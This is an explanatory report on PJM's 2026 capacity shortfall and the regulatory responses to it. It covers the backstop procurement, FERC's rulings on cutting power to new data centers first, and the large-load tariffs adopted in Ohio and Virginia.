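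PJM adds new data each year. For 2028/29 it included a cold spell in January 2025, when plants performed better, and this slightly reduced its estimate of winter risk. The ratings of the main gas plant types rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, partly because storms like Elliott caused fewer shortages in the new simulations. So PJM has started to account for better winter performance, though slowly. It has some reason for caution, because seven days is a small sample and no one knows how the improved plants would cope with a repeat of 2014.

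The cold-air argument is harder to judge. PJM never credits a plant with more than its grid connection rights allow, including any extra rights for winter. A turbine that can produce more in January helps only if the lines can carry the extra power to customers.

Both corrections would apply only to winter. Summer evenings account for nearly 40% of expected shortage days, and PJM may be underestimating the risk on those evenings. On the hottest days in its study, between 2% and 8% of conventional capacity is unavailable. During the mid-July heat wave, outages reached 9.7%. That figure covers a wider range of plants and causes, so the comparison is loose, but it is not evidence that PJM exaggerates the summer risk.

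Energy and Environmental Economics (E3, 2025) was more favorable in its review for PJM's board. But it finished the review eight months before SemiAnalysis published its critique, so the review is not a reply to the critique's specific claims.

The $12 billion estimate of wasted money depends more on prices than on the amount of capacity. Boswall and colleagues recalculated two past auctions with their own ratings and found that customers would have paid $6.7 billion less for 2025/26 with only 14 megawatts less capacity, and $4.9 billion less for 2026/27 with 800 megawatts less. The savings are large because a small change in counted supply can change the price paid to the whole fleet.

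The July auction was different because the price was at its ceiling. Another 3,800 accredited megawatts would have cut the shortfall to about 3,000 megawatts, but the price would have stayed at the ceiling. But combined with the Jefferies estimate, the same correction would leave the region with a surplus of about 3,200 megawatts for 2028/29.

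## The special auction planned to fill the gap

PJM plans to fill the gap with a one-time purchase of new capacity, called the backstop procurement. It would offer developers contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day. PJM meant to announce the winners by 2 December 2026. But FERC suspended the plan on 29 September, largely over how PJM would divide the costs, and PJM now hopes to start taking offers on 1 March 2027.

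Nearly everyone involved says new data centers should pay for the plants built to serve them. But PJM can't bill them directly, because states decide how costs reach individual customers, so households and other businesses could still end up paying. The purchase may also do little for 2028/29, because if a developer starts a gas plant only after winning a contract, the plant will open after that delivery year has ended.

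### From the January principles to the July filing

On 16 January 2026, the governors of PJM's 13 states and the White House's National Energy Dominance Council published a statement of principles for PJM, the first of which called for a "reliability backstop auction" (PJM 2026). The same day, a month after the first shortfall, PJM's board told staff to start writing rules for such a purchase. Utility Dive reported that the governors' principles would inform the work. The board wanted to buy enough capacity to meet the full reliability requirement.

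On 8 April the board opened a fast-track process to settle the details with PJM's members. PJM's April design called for a purchase of about 14.9 gigawatts, more than twice the later target, in March 2027. The governors and the White House had wanted the purchase by September 2026. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, said she was "a bit perplexed" by the March 2027 date, according to E&E News' *FERC presses on with closely watched data center rulemaking* (2026).

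Swett went further at PJM's annual meeting on 12 May. She said that if PJM could not do its job across such a large and varied region, perhaps it "simply has grown too big to function" (Argus Media, *FERC chair questions PJM’s ability to function*, 2026). The following week, PJM's board moved the purchase up to September. Conboy, its chair, said that waiting until 2027 would present "a heightened reliability risk" (Acharya, *PJM moves up ‘backstop’ reliability auction to September*, 2026).

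The July auction gave PJM a new target. Swett said the results compounded existing "alarm bells" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity auction results compound 'alarm bells'*). A week later, she warned that FERC would use its federal authority if PJM failed to propose fundamental changes (Tamborrino, Camacho and Aton, 2026, *FERC warns PJM's power market players against inaction*).

The board chose its final design on 27 July. It passed over another proposal that had won a supermajority of votes, because it doubted that proposal would get PJM enough capacity, as National Law Review (2026) explained. The same article puts the shortfall at about 60 gigawatts, nearly nine times the actual 6.8. PJM filed the plan with FERC on 31 July.

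The final plan has two parts. In the backstop procurement, PJM would buy capacity to cover the shortfall from the July auction. For growth beyond that, PJM relies on data center companies and developers to sign contracts with each other, an approach most of its members preferred. The consulting firm Charles River Associates matches the two sides. Companies had until 21 July to express interest, and PJM expected the first matches in August and further rounds over six to nine months.

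### How the purchase would work

PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) sets out the July design, most of which still stands:

1. **Target.** PJM starts with the capacity missing from the July auction, originally 6,831 accredited megawatts.
2. **Deductions.** It subtracts new supply that buyers have already contracted, new plants in resource plans that states have approved, and commitments by large loads to cut their own demand. This keeps PJM from buying capacity twice for the same data center.
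3. **Sellers.** Only new capacity qualifies, and it must be running by 1 June 2032. A new plant can take over the grid connection of an old one if the owner had announced the old plant's closure by 10 April 2026. Companies can also offer new demand response, but they must name the sites and show contracts with them for the full 15 years.
4. **Selection.** PJM ranks the qualifying offers by how soon they can deliver, and then by price. A battery that can start in 2028 therefore beats a cheaper gas plant that opens in 2030.
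5. **Price.** Each winner receives the price it asked for. Single offers can exceed $555 as long as the average across all winners, weighted by size, does not.

PJM took the $555 limit from the top of its ordinary demand curve for 2028/29.

A winning project goes through the same grid connection studies as any other, and the developer has to include the cost of network upgrades in its offer. Charles River Associates would evaluate the offers with PJM, according to a draft PJM manual (2026). The firm also forecasts data center demand for PJM, so it would influence both the size of the purchase and the choice of winners.

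The contracts pay the difference between the winner's price and the ordinary capacity price. Suppose a developer wins with a 100-megawatt gas plant at a price of $500 per megawatt-day. At a 79% rating, the plant counts as 79 accredited megawatts. The developer must offer it in every base auction at a price of zero, so that PJM always accepts it. If the auction price is $325, the developer gets $325 from the auction and $175 under the contract. That comes to about $14.4 million a year, including about $5 million from the contract. If the auction price later rises to $600, the developer pays back $100.

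The owner carries the risk that PJM changes the plant's rating. If the rating falls from 79% to 76%, the contract covers only 76 megawatts and the owner loses about $550,000 a year.

The developer also carries some of the risk of delay. To make the offer, the developer in this example would have to deposit about $8.7 million. If the plant is late, PJM charges 20% of the contract price, or about $2.9 million a year, and cancels the contract after three years. Developers don't owe this charge if an unfinished grid upgrade is the only cause of the delay.

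All contracts end with the 2042/43 delivery year, regardless of when the plant opens, so a plant that opens on the last permitted day gets 11 years instead of 15.

That end date matters because few large plants could be ready for 2028/29. PJM now plans to name the winners on 10 May 2027. A developer who then needs 44 months for a gas plant would finish around January 2031, more than a year and a half after the delivery year ends. Batteries, demand response and projects already under way could be faster, and PJM's ranking favors them. Even so, developers seem unlikely to be able to supply anything close to 6,831 megawatts by June 2028.

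### What the contracts could cost

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, put the cost at up to $20 billion, Howland reported in August. That is about what the full purchase would come to at the price limit:

6,831 megawatts × $555 × 365 days × 15 years ≈ $20.8 billion

If the ordinary capacity price stayed at $325 for 15 years, about $12.2 billion of this would come through the regular auctions. The special charge for the contracts would cover the other $8.6 billion, or roughly $570 million a year. The charge would shrink if the regular price rose, and could become a credit. It would also be lower if many of the plants opened late, because their contracts would be shorter.

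After utilities cut their forecasts, the Jefferies analysts' low estimate of the target was 630 megawatts. At that level, the total would be about $1.9 billion, including about $800 million in special charges.

The postponement may have spared customers a large commitment based on an outdated forecast. If PJM had bought all 6,831 megawatts in the autumn and then needed only 630, customers would have owed up to about $520 million a year in special charges for the other 6,200. The extra plants might still have helped in 2029/30, when the region could be short again, but the backstop procurement is not meant to fill that gap.

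### How the cost reaches a data center, or doesn't

PJM would divide the special charge first among zones, and then among the load-serving entities in each zone. In July it proposed to base each zone's share on how much the zone's demand would grow between the summers of 2026 and 2028, according to the January 2026 forecast. The shares would stay the same for 15 years.

Within a zone, the local utility would tell PJM which suppliers should pay. If a utility gave no instructions, PJM would spread the charge across everyone in the zone according to their share of peak demand.

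Suppose a zone has to cover 100 megawatts of the purchase, entirely because of one planned data center. The contracts average $525 per megawatt-day and the regular capacity price is $325, so the zone owes the $200 difference, or 100 × $200 × 365 = $7.3 million a year. Once it opens, the data center will account for 5% of the zone's peak demand.

| What happens | Data center pays each year | Other customers pay each year |
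|---|---|---|
| The utility assigns the charge to the data center's supplier, which passes it on in full | $7.3 million | nothing |
| The utility gives no instructions, so PJM spreads the charge over the zone | about $0.4 million | about $6.9 million |
| The utility supplies the data center itself and adds the charge to its general rates | about $0.4 million | about $6.9 million |
| The data center never opens | nothing | $7.3 million |

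In the third case, PJM has sent the charge to the right company, but the state has no separate rate for large loads, so all customers still share the cost. PJM acknowledged this weakness. In its filing, it relied on each state to decide which customers, including which large loads, should bear the costs. Its board said "state action will be essential", as quoted by the American Public Power Association.

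The fourth case is the most expensive for ordinary customers. Under the July rules, the zone would owe its share until 2043, about $110 million over 15 years, even if the data center that justified it was never built.

PJM would have exempted utilities that supply their own capacity under the Fixed Resource Requirement. PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) also describes two limited opt-outs. One was for utilities that states don't regulate and that had no way to assign the costs to large loads, such as some municipal utilities and cooperatives. The other was for areas that meet their needs by reducing peak demand under a program in state law.

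### FERC's order of 29 September

FERC accepted the plan on 29 September but suspended it for five months, according to the Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* (2026). It set up a hearing, conducted in writing, on three parts of the proposal:

- how PJM would divide the costs
- what a transmission owner would owe if it left PJM before the contracts ended
- how much collateral load-serving entities would have to provide

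FERC left the main design for buying capacity out of the hearing. It also opened a proceeding that would let it change the rules itself, but encouraged PJM to skip the hearing by filing a new proposal that addressed FERC's concerns.

All three issues affect who would pay if something went wrong during the 15 years. The first determines whether a zone keeps paying for data centers that never open. Under the exit rule PJM proposed in July, a transmission owner whose customers owed charges would have to pay everything still outstanding before it could leave. This would keep the remaining customers from inheriting its share.

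The collateral was very large compared with the likely bill. PJM wanted $1.5 million for each megawatt a supplier was responsible for, or $150 million for 100 megawatts. If the contracts cost $555 and the regular price stayed at $325, the special charge on those 100 megawatts would total only about $126 million over the whole 15 years. Across the region, suppliers would have had to put up about $10 billion for the full purchase. If one defaulted anyway, the others would have had to cover its payments.

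PJM postponed the purchase the next day. Howland reported that Swett called the situation at PJM a "mess". Her criticism of the cost rules was reasonable, because PJM had left them to the states without any guarantee that they would act. But PJM had shortened its schedule by about six months after she and the governors asked for an earlier date. In April, the March 2027 date had perplexed her. After FERC's suspension, the purchase is again scheduled for that month.

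In August, FERC also opened dispute resolution proceedings on PJM's governance and its process for consulting members. "We simply cannot have a market that falls short" at such a time, Swett said in comments published by FERC (2026).

In October, DOE pressed PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure they need (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026). It also made a rare filing at FERC. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, quoted DOE's suggestion that PJM continuously track whether each project enters service or "is delayed, reduced, or cancelled". This tracking could help PJM charge the customers responsible for the costs. It would be hard to combine with cost shares fixed for 15 years, because PJM would keep charging a data center's zone even if it knew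 the project had been canceled.

### The October amendment

PJM followed FERC's suggestion and filed a new version on 29 October. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) describes changes to all three disputed parts, along with a new schedule.

| | July proposal | October amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Period for offers | 30 September to 21 October 2026 | 1 to 28 March 2027 |
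| Results | by 2 December 2026 | 10 May 2027 |
| Starting target | 6,831 megawatts | recalculated with newer information |
| Basis for each zone's share | forecast growth in all demand, 2026 to 2028 | growth in large loads from the actual 2026 peak to the 2028/29 forecast |
| Collateral from suppliers | $1.5 million per megawatt | a lower uniform rate and revised payment terms |
| Leaving PJM | transmission owners pay everything outstanding first | load-serving entities stay responsible until the contracts end |
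| Opt-out for some municipal utilities and cooperatives | yes | no |
| Limit on the average price | $555 | $555 |

The new basis for zone shares could greatly change how much each zone pays. Suppose one zone expects 400 megawatts of new data centers, while its other demand falls by 300 megawatts because a factory closes. A second zone has no new data centers, but population growth adds 100 megawatts. Total demand grows by 100 megawatts in both zones, so they would pay the same under the July rule, but the first zone would pay everything under the October rule.

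Utilities will have to report their firm large-load growth before the backstop procurement opens. On 9 October, FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and its plan for a registry of such customers, but the same order rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to new data centers first. PJM's board had intended the registry to help run the procurement, according to PJM (2026).

The amendment makes customers in one zone less likely to pay for growth in another, but it can't guarantee that data centers pay for the growth they cause within their own zone. In the example above, a state without a separate rate for large loads would still have this problem.

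The consulting firm ICF concluded that the revised plan reduces the risks to utilities, Howland reported in November. This is plausible because lower collateral frees up money that suppliers would otherwise have to set aside, but it also leaves everyone else with less protection if a supplier fails.

FERC normally has 60 days to act on a filing of this kind, so the deadline is about 28 December. The five-month suspension ends around the end of February, just before PJM wants to open the purchase. PJM would set the final target on 28 April, after its new demand forecast comes out in January.

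The later date also complicates the base auction, which opens on 9 December and will now come before the backstop procurement. PJM had wanted to finish the procurement first so that it would know which new plants were coming. In the July design, PJM excluded any new project that had already sold capacity in a base auction for a future year. If it keeps that rule, a developer who sells capacity in December could lose the chance of a long contract in March. Developers who have not yet notified PJM that they will make an offer might wait, which would reduce the supply in December.

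### Who should pay

PJM's board argues that large new users should bear the costs they cause, and says the federal government, the states and the large users themselves have all taken this position. The disagreement is about what those costs include and who should carry the risk until a data center opens.

Consumer advocates have the most reason to worry about the default rule. If a zone's utility or state does nothing, existing customers pay most of the special charge, even though they did not ask for the new plants and many already pay the capped auction price. This helps explain why advocates from five states want data center companies to pay for a separate purchase. That would also remove the need for every state to write its own rules before the first payments are due.

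Utilities and other suppliers would owe PJM the money whether or not they could collect it from the data center. A supplier with one very large customer could be ruined if that customer canceled. A regulated utility might be able to recover the loss from its other customers, but its state commission could refuse. Suppliers therefore have good reason to want low collateral and to seek a firm commitment from the data center before they accept a share of the purchase.

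Developers of new plants mainly need a buyer who will still be paying in 15 years. They benefit from spreading the cost across millions of customers, who are less likely to default than one data center company. Owners of existing plants have more to lose, because the new plants will enter every base auction at a price of zero and, once the region has enough capacity, lower the price other plants receive. The owners can reasonably argue that data centers should sign contracts directly, rather than have subsidized plants compete in the regular market.

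Data center companies can accept the principle and still object to paying for the whole gap, because power plant closures and slow construction also contributed to it, and a stronger reserve protects every customer. They can also fairly complain that if half the planned data centers in a zone never open, the companies that do build could end up paying for capacity meant for the others. A company that has already paid for a new plant of its own should not have to pay for a second one through the backstop procurement.

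The choice also affects how much PJM needs to buy. If other customers cover 95% of the special charge, as in the example's second case, a data center company has little reason to sign an expensive contract for a new plant. If the company has to pay the whole charge, a direct contract at a similar price gives it some control over the terms at no extra cost. More companies would then sign their own contracts, and PJM could subtract those plants from its target.

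DOE's tracking idea would tie bills more closely to projects, but it would not settle who pays for a half-built plant after its data center is canceled. The developer would still have a contract with PJM, and someone would have to pay the missing customer's share. The safest solution is for the data center company to provide a guarantee covering its share before PJM signs any contract. PJM can't demand a guarantee directly from a retail customer, but a utility can if its state regulator approves.

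## The plan to cut power to new data centers first

PJM's other main remedy was meant to cover the years before enough new plants open. It would have let new data centers connect without bringing their own capacity, but when supplies ran low, PJM would have cut their power before other customers'. On 9 October 2026, FERC rejected most of the plan. It found that parts appeared to fall outside its authority and that PJM had not shown the rest to be fair. FERC accepted only PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such customers.

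PJM therefore has no rule that cuts power to new data centers first. The decision leaves the issue "largely in the hands of states", according to SEJ's news summary *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

### From August 2025 to Connect and Manage

PJM first proposed the idea in August 2025 as "non-capacity-backed load". Some large new power users would not have paid for capacity, and in return PJM could have cut their power early in an emergency. PJM wanted the plan to be voluntary at first, but compulsory if too few users volunteered.

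Data center companies called the compulsory part discriminatory. Utilities and power producers questioned whether PJM had any authority over retail customers. Producers also objected that removing demand from the auction would lower capacity prices. PJM dropped the compulsory version that autumn. In the *Executive Summary* (2025) of its November package for large loads, PJM promised to accommodate them "as efficiently and reliably as possible". PJM's members voted on a dozen competing packages that month and endorsed none.

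A month later, the base auction fell short for the first time, and the board revived the compulsory approach. PJM (2026) told FERC in January that the board had chosen "Connect and Manage" for new large loads that did not bring their own generation. In July the board renamed it the Interim Resource Adequacy Service. Conboy (2026) explained in *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* that the old name was misleading because the proposal did not cover how customers connect to the grid.

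### How the service would have worked

PJM filed the plan with FERC on 13 August 2026 and wanted it to take effect on 1 June 2027. The main rules come from PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026) and from Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*:

1. **Size.** A large load is a customer with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site, including some linked facilities within a mile.
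2. **Start date.** The service would cover only demand added after 1 June 2027. If a site grew from 30 to 60 megawatts after that date, the additional 30 would count.
3. **Quantity.** For each delivery year, PJM would compare the capacity shortage with the new large loads that had no matching new capacity. The smaller of the two would set the most it could cut.
4. **Choice of customers.** PJM would divide that quantity among zones. The local utility, together with the state, would decide which customers had to reduce their use.
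5. **Notice.** PJM would first issue an alert and a warning. Once it ordered a cut, the utility would have ten minutes to complete it.
6. **Backup power.** A data center could keep running on its own generators if its permits allowed, as long as it stopped drawing power from the grid.

PJM would order these cuts after running the available power plants and stopping some exports, but before calling on most demand response, meaning customers who have volunteered to be cut. The new data centers would have less time to react than those volunteers and could not opt out unless they brought their own capacity.

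The data centers would have received some compensation. PJM proposed a maximum rate of half the penalty that power plants pay for failing to perform in an emergency. That maximum equals the rate for demand response at that stage. State authorities would have decided which customers paid for the compensation. A data center could have waived the money, for example to honor the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a Trump administration initiative in which companies promise to "build, bring, or buy" the generation they need.

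### How much power, and for how long

PJM limited the cuts to the size of the shortage because being able to switch off that much demand first should give everyone else roughly the reliability they would have had with full reserves. This works only if there is enough new demand to cut.

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the forecast. Power Magazine reports that PJM expected data centers to add about 30,000 megawatts to peak demand between 2024 and 2030, or about 5,000 a year. Suppose large loads add 5,000 megawatts between June 2027 and summer 2028 without bringing any new capacity. The amount of demand to cut is the shortage divided by July's multiplier of 0.94.

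| | With July's shortfall | With the Jefferies low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage (accredited megawatts) | 6,831 | 630 |
| Demand equal to the shortage (megawatts) | about 7,270 | about 670 |
| New large loads without capacity (megawatts, assumed) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Most that PJM could cut (megawatts) | 5,000 | about 670 |
| Share of a 300-megawatt data center, if utilities spread the cuts evenly | 300 | about 40 |

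In the first case, PJM could cut off every new large load and still be about 2,100 accredited megawatts short. Other customers would be better protected but would not get their full reserve back. In the second case, the average data center would face losing only about an eighth of its supply. (A lower forecast would probably also mean fewer new data centers, which would raise each one's share.)

Within those limits, PJM would cut only as much power as it needed to on a given day. Christopher Pilong, PJM's senior director of operations planning, told FERC that the service, abbreviated IRAS, "does not require PJM to reduce affected load whenever an IRAS requirement exists". So a data center might go a year without a cut.

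PJM's published design doesn't include an estimate of how many hours a year new data centers would be cut off. Data centers in the first group would lose grid power more often than PJM's simulations show shortages (0.348 hours a year), because the simulations count only the hours when supply still falls short after demand response. If the service had existed on 2 July 2026, when some demand response customers cut their use for eight hours, new data centers could have been off the grid for at least as long. A site with enough fuel and the right permits could have kept operating, but one with only batteries might have had to shut down.

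### How a data center could avoid being cut

A company could escape the service by bringing enough new capacity. For a 300-megawatt data center, July's multiplier gives a requirement of about 282 accredited megawatts. A gas plant with a 79% rating would need an installed capacity of about 357 megawatts:

300 × 0.9401 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 357

The company could spread this capacity over several plants anywhere in PJM's region. Expansions of existing plants and new demand response would also count, but postponing a plant's retirement would not. For ten years, the owner of a qualifying plant would have to offer its capacity at whatever price the auction set. PJM would check the match only against the plant's first-year rating, so the data center would keep its protection even if the rating later fell. Capacity from the planned backstop procurement could also exempt a data center.

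A data center that arranged for a power plant would leave the group cut first only once the plant was running. If the data center opened in 2028 and its gas plant in 2031, PJM could cut the data center's power in the years between, though it might first cut data centers that had made no arrangements. Once the plant was open, a breakdown during an emergency would not put the data center back in the group cut first. The plant's owner would face the usual penalties instead.

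PJM also wanted to exclude new large loads from its auctions, starting with the one for 2029/30, unless they brought their own capacity. The exclusion would have covered growth beyond the forecast PJM used in July. PJM argued that other customers "should not be exposed to the price impacts" of this growth, according to Power Magazine.

Leaving out new large loads without capacity would have lowered the requirement in the December 2026 auction by about 5,500 accredited megawatts if those loads accounted for all of the growth forecast for 2029/30. The plants that PJM secured in July would still have fallen well short of the lower requirement, as with a one-year delay in demand, so the price might have reached its ceiling anyway. PJM abandoned the exclusion after FERC's October decision.

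### Where federal authority ends

FERC regulates the high-voltage grid and wholesale markets that supply a data center in PJM's region, while the state regulates the service that a local utility sells to the data center. PJM gets its powers from rules that FERC approves, so it can't do anything that FERC lacks the authority to order.

The boundary is harder to find when a data center is built next to a power plant, an arrangement known as co-location. The plant may power the data center directly, but the data center can still need the wider grid when the plant breaks down. In December 2025, FERC found that PJM's rules for co-location were unclear and inconsistent, and ordered changes. Swett said clearer rules would "release the bottleneck of large load investments".

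In FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), the commission required PJM to offer three kinds of transmission service to the companies that buy it for co-located loads:

- ordinary service for all the power the data center needs
- firm service up to an agreed number of megawatts, for a data center that will rely on its neighboring plant for the rest
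- non-firm service, which is available only when the grid has room and there is no emergency

FERC (2026) also describes an interim version of the ordinary service, for use until the necessary grid upgrades are finished.

Customers on non-firm service do not pay for generating capacity, and PJM does not have to plan for their demand, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. This is close to PJM's original idea of August 2025, except that customers choose the service and know its terms in advance. It is also a transmission service, which gives FERC a much stronger legal basis.

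FERC also tightened PJM's older rules for generators on a customer's own site. It found that PJM did not fully count the demand that these generators served when planning for reliability, which shifted costs to other customers.

But FERC left one question largely open. Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026) explains that FERC claimed authority over connecting the power plant and over transmission service for the data center. It declined to settle fully who regulates the connection of a data center itself to the interstate grid. The positions by then were roughly these:

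| Matter | Who has authority |
|---|---|
| Wholesale power and capacity prices | FERC |
| Transmission service between states | FERC |
| Connecting a power plant for a co-located data center to the interstate grid | FERC |
| Connecting a data center itself to the interstate grid | Disputed |
| Retail rates and terms of service | States |
| Where power plants are built and what kinds | States |

DOE had tried to settle the disputed point two months earlier. On 23 October 2025, it proposed a rule to FERC under a rarely used power and argued that FERC had jurisdiction over connecting large loads to the interstate grid, according to the law firm White & Case.

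### The June 2026 orders

FERC responded in June 2026 by ordering PJM and other regional grid operators to "show cause", which meant that each had to justify its existing rules for large loads or propose better ones. It did not adopt the national rule that DOE had sought. Sorg and Paullin (2026) wrote in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC had done less than the administration wanted but had put grid operators on a "short leash".

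The operators had 30 days to report whether they had enough generation and 60 days to respond to the orders. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would impose its own solutions if they failed. "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty," he added (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

That month, FERC also ruled on challenges to its December decision. National Law Review reported that FERC upheld most of its findings and accepted some of PJM's new co-location rules but rejected others.

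Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's June order to PJM did not address who should pay for the grid upgrades data centers require (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). These costs are separate from the cost of capacity, so even a data center that brings its own power plant can raise other customers' bills if those customers help pay for its transmission lines.

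PJM (2026) argued in its 30-day report, filed on 20 July, that cutting power to uncovered data centers first would let all large loads connect while protecting other customers from the resulting shortage. Three weeks later, it asked FERC to approve the plan.

### What FERC rejected in October

FERC rejected both the Interim Resource Adequacy Service and the rules for avoiding it by bringing new capacity. According to the Troutman Energy Report, parts of the proposal appeared to be outside FERC's jurisdiction, and PJM had not shown that other parts were reasonable and free of undue discrimination. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, also reported that FERC thought the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory.

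PJM had tried to avoid the first problem by giving each zone a number of megawatts and letting utilities and states choose the customers. In the detailed design, PJM acknowledged doubts about whether it could require individual customers to take part.

Yet the design left states with limited choices. PJM would have decided which class of retail customers faced cuts and how they could avoid them, and it would have required their utilities to run a compensation program. A state that wanted to treat all its customers alike could not simply have opted out. PJM's decisions would have come close to setting the terms of retail service, over which states have "exclusive authority", according to the description of the December order in Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

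The plan would discriminate between otherwise identical data centers based on when they opened. Suppose one opens in May 2027 and another in July, and each uses 300 megawatts and brings no new capacity. They would put the same strain on the grid in summer 2028, but PJM would cut power to the second before the first. Federal law allows a grid operator to treat customers differently if it has a good enough reason. PJM's reason was that new large loads were causing the shortage, but the data center that opened in May would have contributed to it too.

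PJM would have had a stronger case if it had based the order of cuts on something that affects the grid, such as how quickly a site can reduce its demand. The cutoff date does protect companies that built before they could have planned for the rule, and the 50-megawatt threshold keeps the number of customers manageable. But neither justifies treating a 300-megawatt data center differently because it opened two months earlier.

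FERC ruled only on this proposal, and PJM had to prove that its terms were fair. The ruling does not require data centers to always have the same protection as homes. A state could still create different classes of service under its own laws, and a data center can still volunteer for cuts through demand response.

### Who wanted what

FERC had already rejected the opposite approach in March 2026, when it denied a complaint from the market monitor. The monitor had asked FERC to establish that PJM could refuse to connect large loads until there was enough capacity. Supporters of the complaint had told FERC that PJM "can and must say 'no'" to undisciplined growth, according to RTO Insider.

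For data center companies, Connect and Manage was better than waiting years for a power plant. But the risk would have been hard to price, since PJM set no limit on the hours they could be cut and the amount of power at risk could change from year to year. They could also have paid twice for reliability, because PJM planned to add any power they gave up back into the demand figures it uses to divide capacity costs. Being cut would not have lowered their share, so a data center included in the July forecast could have helped pay for the region's capacity and still lost power first.

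Utilities would have done most of the work: choosing the customers, cutting their power within ten minutes and administering the payments. They would also have faced complaints if a cut damaged equipment or interrupted an important service. A utility whose large customers could not switch to backup power that quickly might have had to disconnect them to meet the deadline.

States had good reason to protect their authority over retail service, but letting each state decide could produce 14 sets of rules for one shared grid. If Ohio cuts new data centers early and Virginia does not, Ohio's data centers give up power that helps keep Virginia's running. The industry group Advanced Energy United reported that many advocates wanted a regional definition of new capacity for this reason. It also quoted PJM's warning that without state action, residential customers "may be disproportionately impacted"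 by costs and outages.

Some state legislators pressed PJM to cut power to new data centers before it called on demand response, and PJM adopted that order. Virginia's utility regulator and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, sent PJM's board a joint letter on the plan, so the states and the industry were not always on opposite sides.

The plan offered households protection from outages and some protection from higher capacity prices. Its weak point was compensation, because if a state made all customers in a zone pay, households would be paying data centers to ease a shortage that the data centers had helped create. PJM replied that the cuts were a service to everyone else. That is a reasonable argument for paying customers who volunteer, but a less convincing one for paying customers who connected knowing the grid lacked capacity for them.

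### What remains, and what PJM has proposed since

PJM can still collect information for the registry, but FERC has rejected the rules for its main use, which was deciding whose power to cut. In July, E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* had described the registry as the foundation for those decisions.

Under PJM's July design, utilities would report each large load's location, opening date, expected growth, backup generators and any new capacity it brings. Existing sites would have to register by 1 March 2027. State regulators, utilities, the market monitor and FERC would have access to the details, while the public would see combined figures. The reports should make it easier to spot data centers that are late or that several utilities have counted. Grid operators would also know how much backup generation they could call on in an emergency.

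For now, PJM can direct data centers to use that backup power only with DOE's permission and when few other options remain. Its rejected plan would have taken them off the grid several steps earlier.

Another federal effort affects data centers directly, but it deals with how their equipment behaves rather than with the region's capacity. A data center that suddenly drops off the grid can cause trouble even when there is plenty of power. In July, FERC told the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory reliability standards for the grid, to address the risks from large computing sites. On 21 October, NERC asked FERC to approve new registration categories for the owners and operators of those sites, according to the Troutman Energy Report.

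PJM's main proposal since the rejection is Fast Energization, its November plan to study new power plants and large loads together. Joint studies could help a data center open at the same time as the plant that will supply it. But they don't determine whose power PJM cuts if the plant is late. Other grid operators emphasized that problem more in their proposals, which included flexible demand and rules for customers who bring capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

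## What states and utilities did

In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for new data centers, which left the states largely responsible for setting terms for these customers. Ohio already requires large new data centers to pay for most of the grid capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it, and Virginia will do the same from January 2027. These rules discourage speculative requests, which should make PJM's forecasts more accurate. They do less to make data centers pay for new power plants, particularly in Ohio.

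Several utilities that no longer own power plants also want a role in building them again, and governors want more influence over PJM. Neither effort has progressed as far as the new rates.

### Minimum payments in Ohio and Virginia

A utility may build expensive lines and substations for a data center that opens late, uses less power than planned or never opens. The utility's other customers could then have to cover the cost. Large-load tariffs, which are special rates and contract terms for very large users, are meant to reduce this risk.

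AEP Ohio, a subsidiary of American Electric Power, applied for a data center tariff in May 2024. Two groups then proposed rival settlements. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a manufacturers' group signed the first. AEP Ohio, Walmart, the state's consumer advocate (the Ohio Consumers' Counsel) and the staff of the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) signed the second, which the commission adopted on 9 July 2025. PUCO (2025) lists all the signatories. The consumer advocate argued that the technology companies' version would have shifted more costs onto households, according to its *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026).

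Virginia's regulator, the State Corporation Commission, approved a similar arrangement for Dominion in November 2025. WYDaily (2025) reported that the new rate class, GS-5, would cover customers who need at least 25 megawatts. The commission largely rejected softer terms that data center companies had jointly proposed, according to the Thomas Jefferson Institute's *The SCC Decides*.

| | AEP Ohio | Dominion Energy Virginia |
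|---|---|---|
| Start date | 23 July 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Customers | New data centers and expansions of at least 25 megawatts | All users of at least 25 megawatts, with some exemptions for long-standing customers |
| Minimum payment | 60% to 85% of reserved capacity, depending on size | 85% for transmission and distribution, 60% for generation |
| Contract length | 8 years, plus a build-up period of up to 4 | 14 years, including a build-up period of up to 4 |
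| Cost of leaving early | 3 years of minimum payments, and only from 5 years after the build-up | All minimum payments left in the contract |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum payments, unless the company has strong credit and enough cash | Required |

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets the Ohio terms. A 25-megawatt site must pay for at least 60% of the capacity it reserves, and this minimum rises to 85% at about 117 megawatts. A data center that reserves 300 megawatts therefore pays for at least 255, even if it uses only 100. During the build-up period it can reserve less, starting at 150 megawatts in the first year.

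The old minimum was 60%, according to a document AEP prepared for PJM, or 65%, according to the law firm Vorys. The percentage has hardly changed for the smallest sites, but they now face longer commitments and stricter collateral rules.

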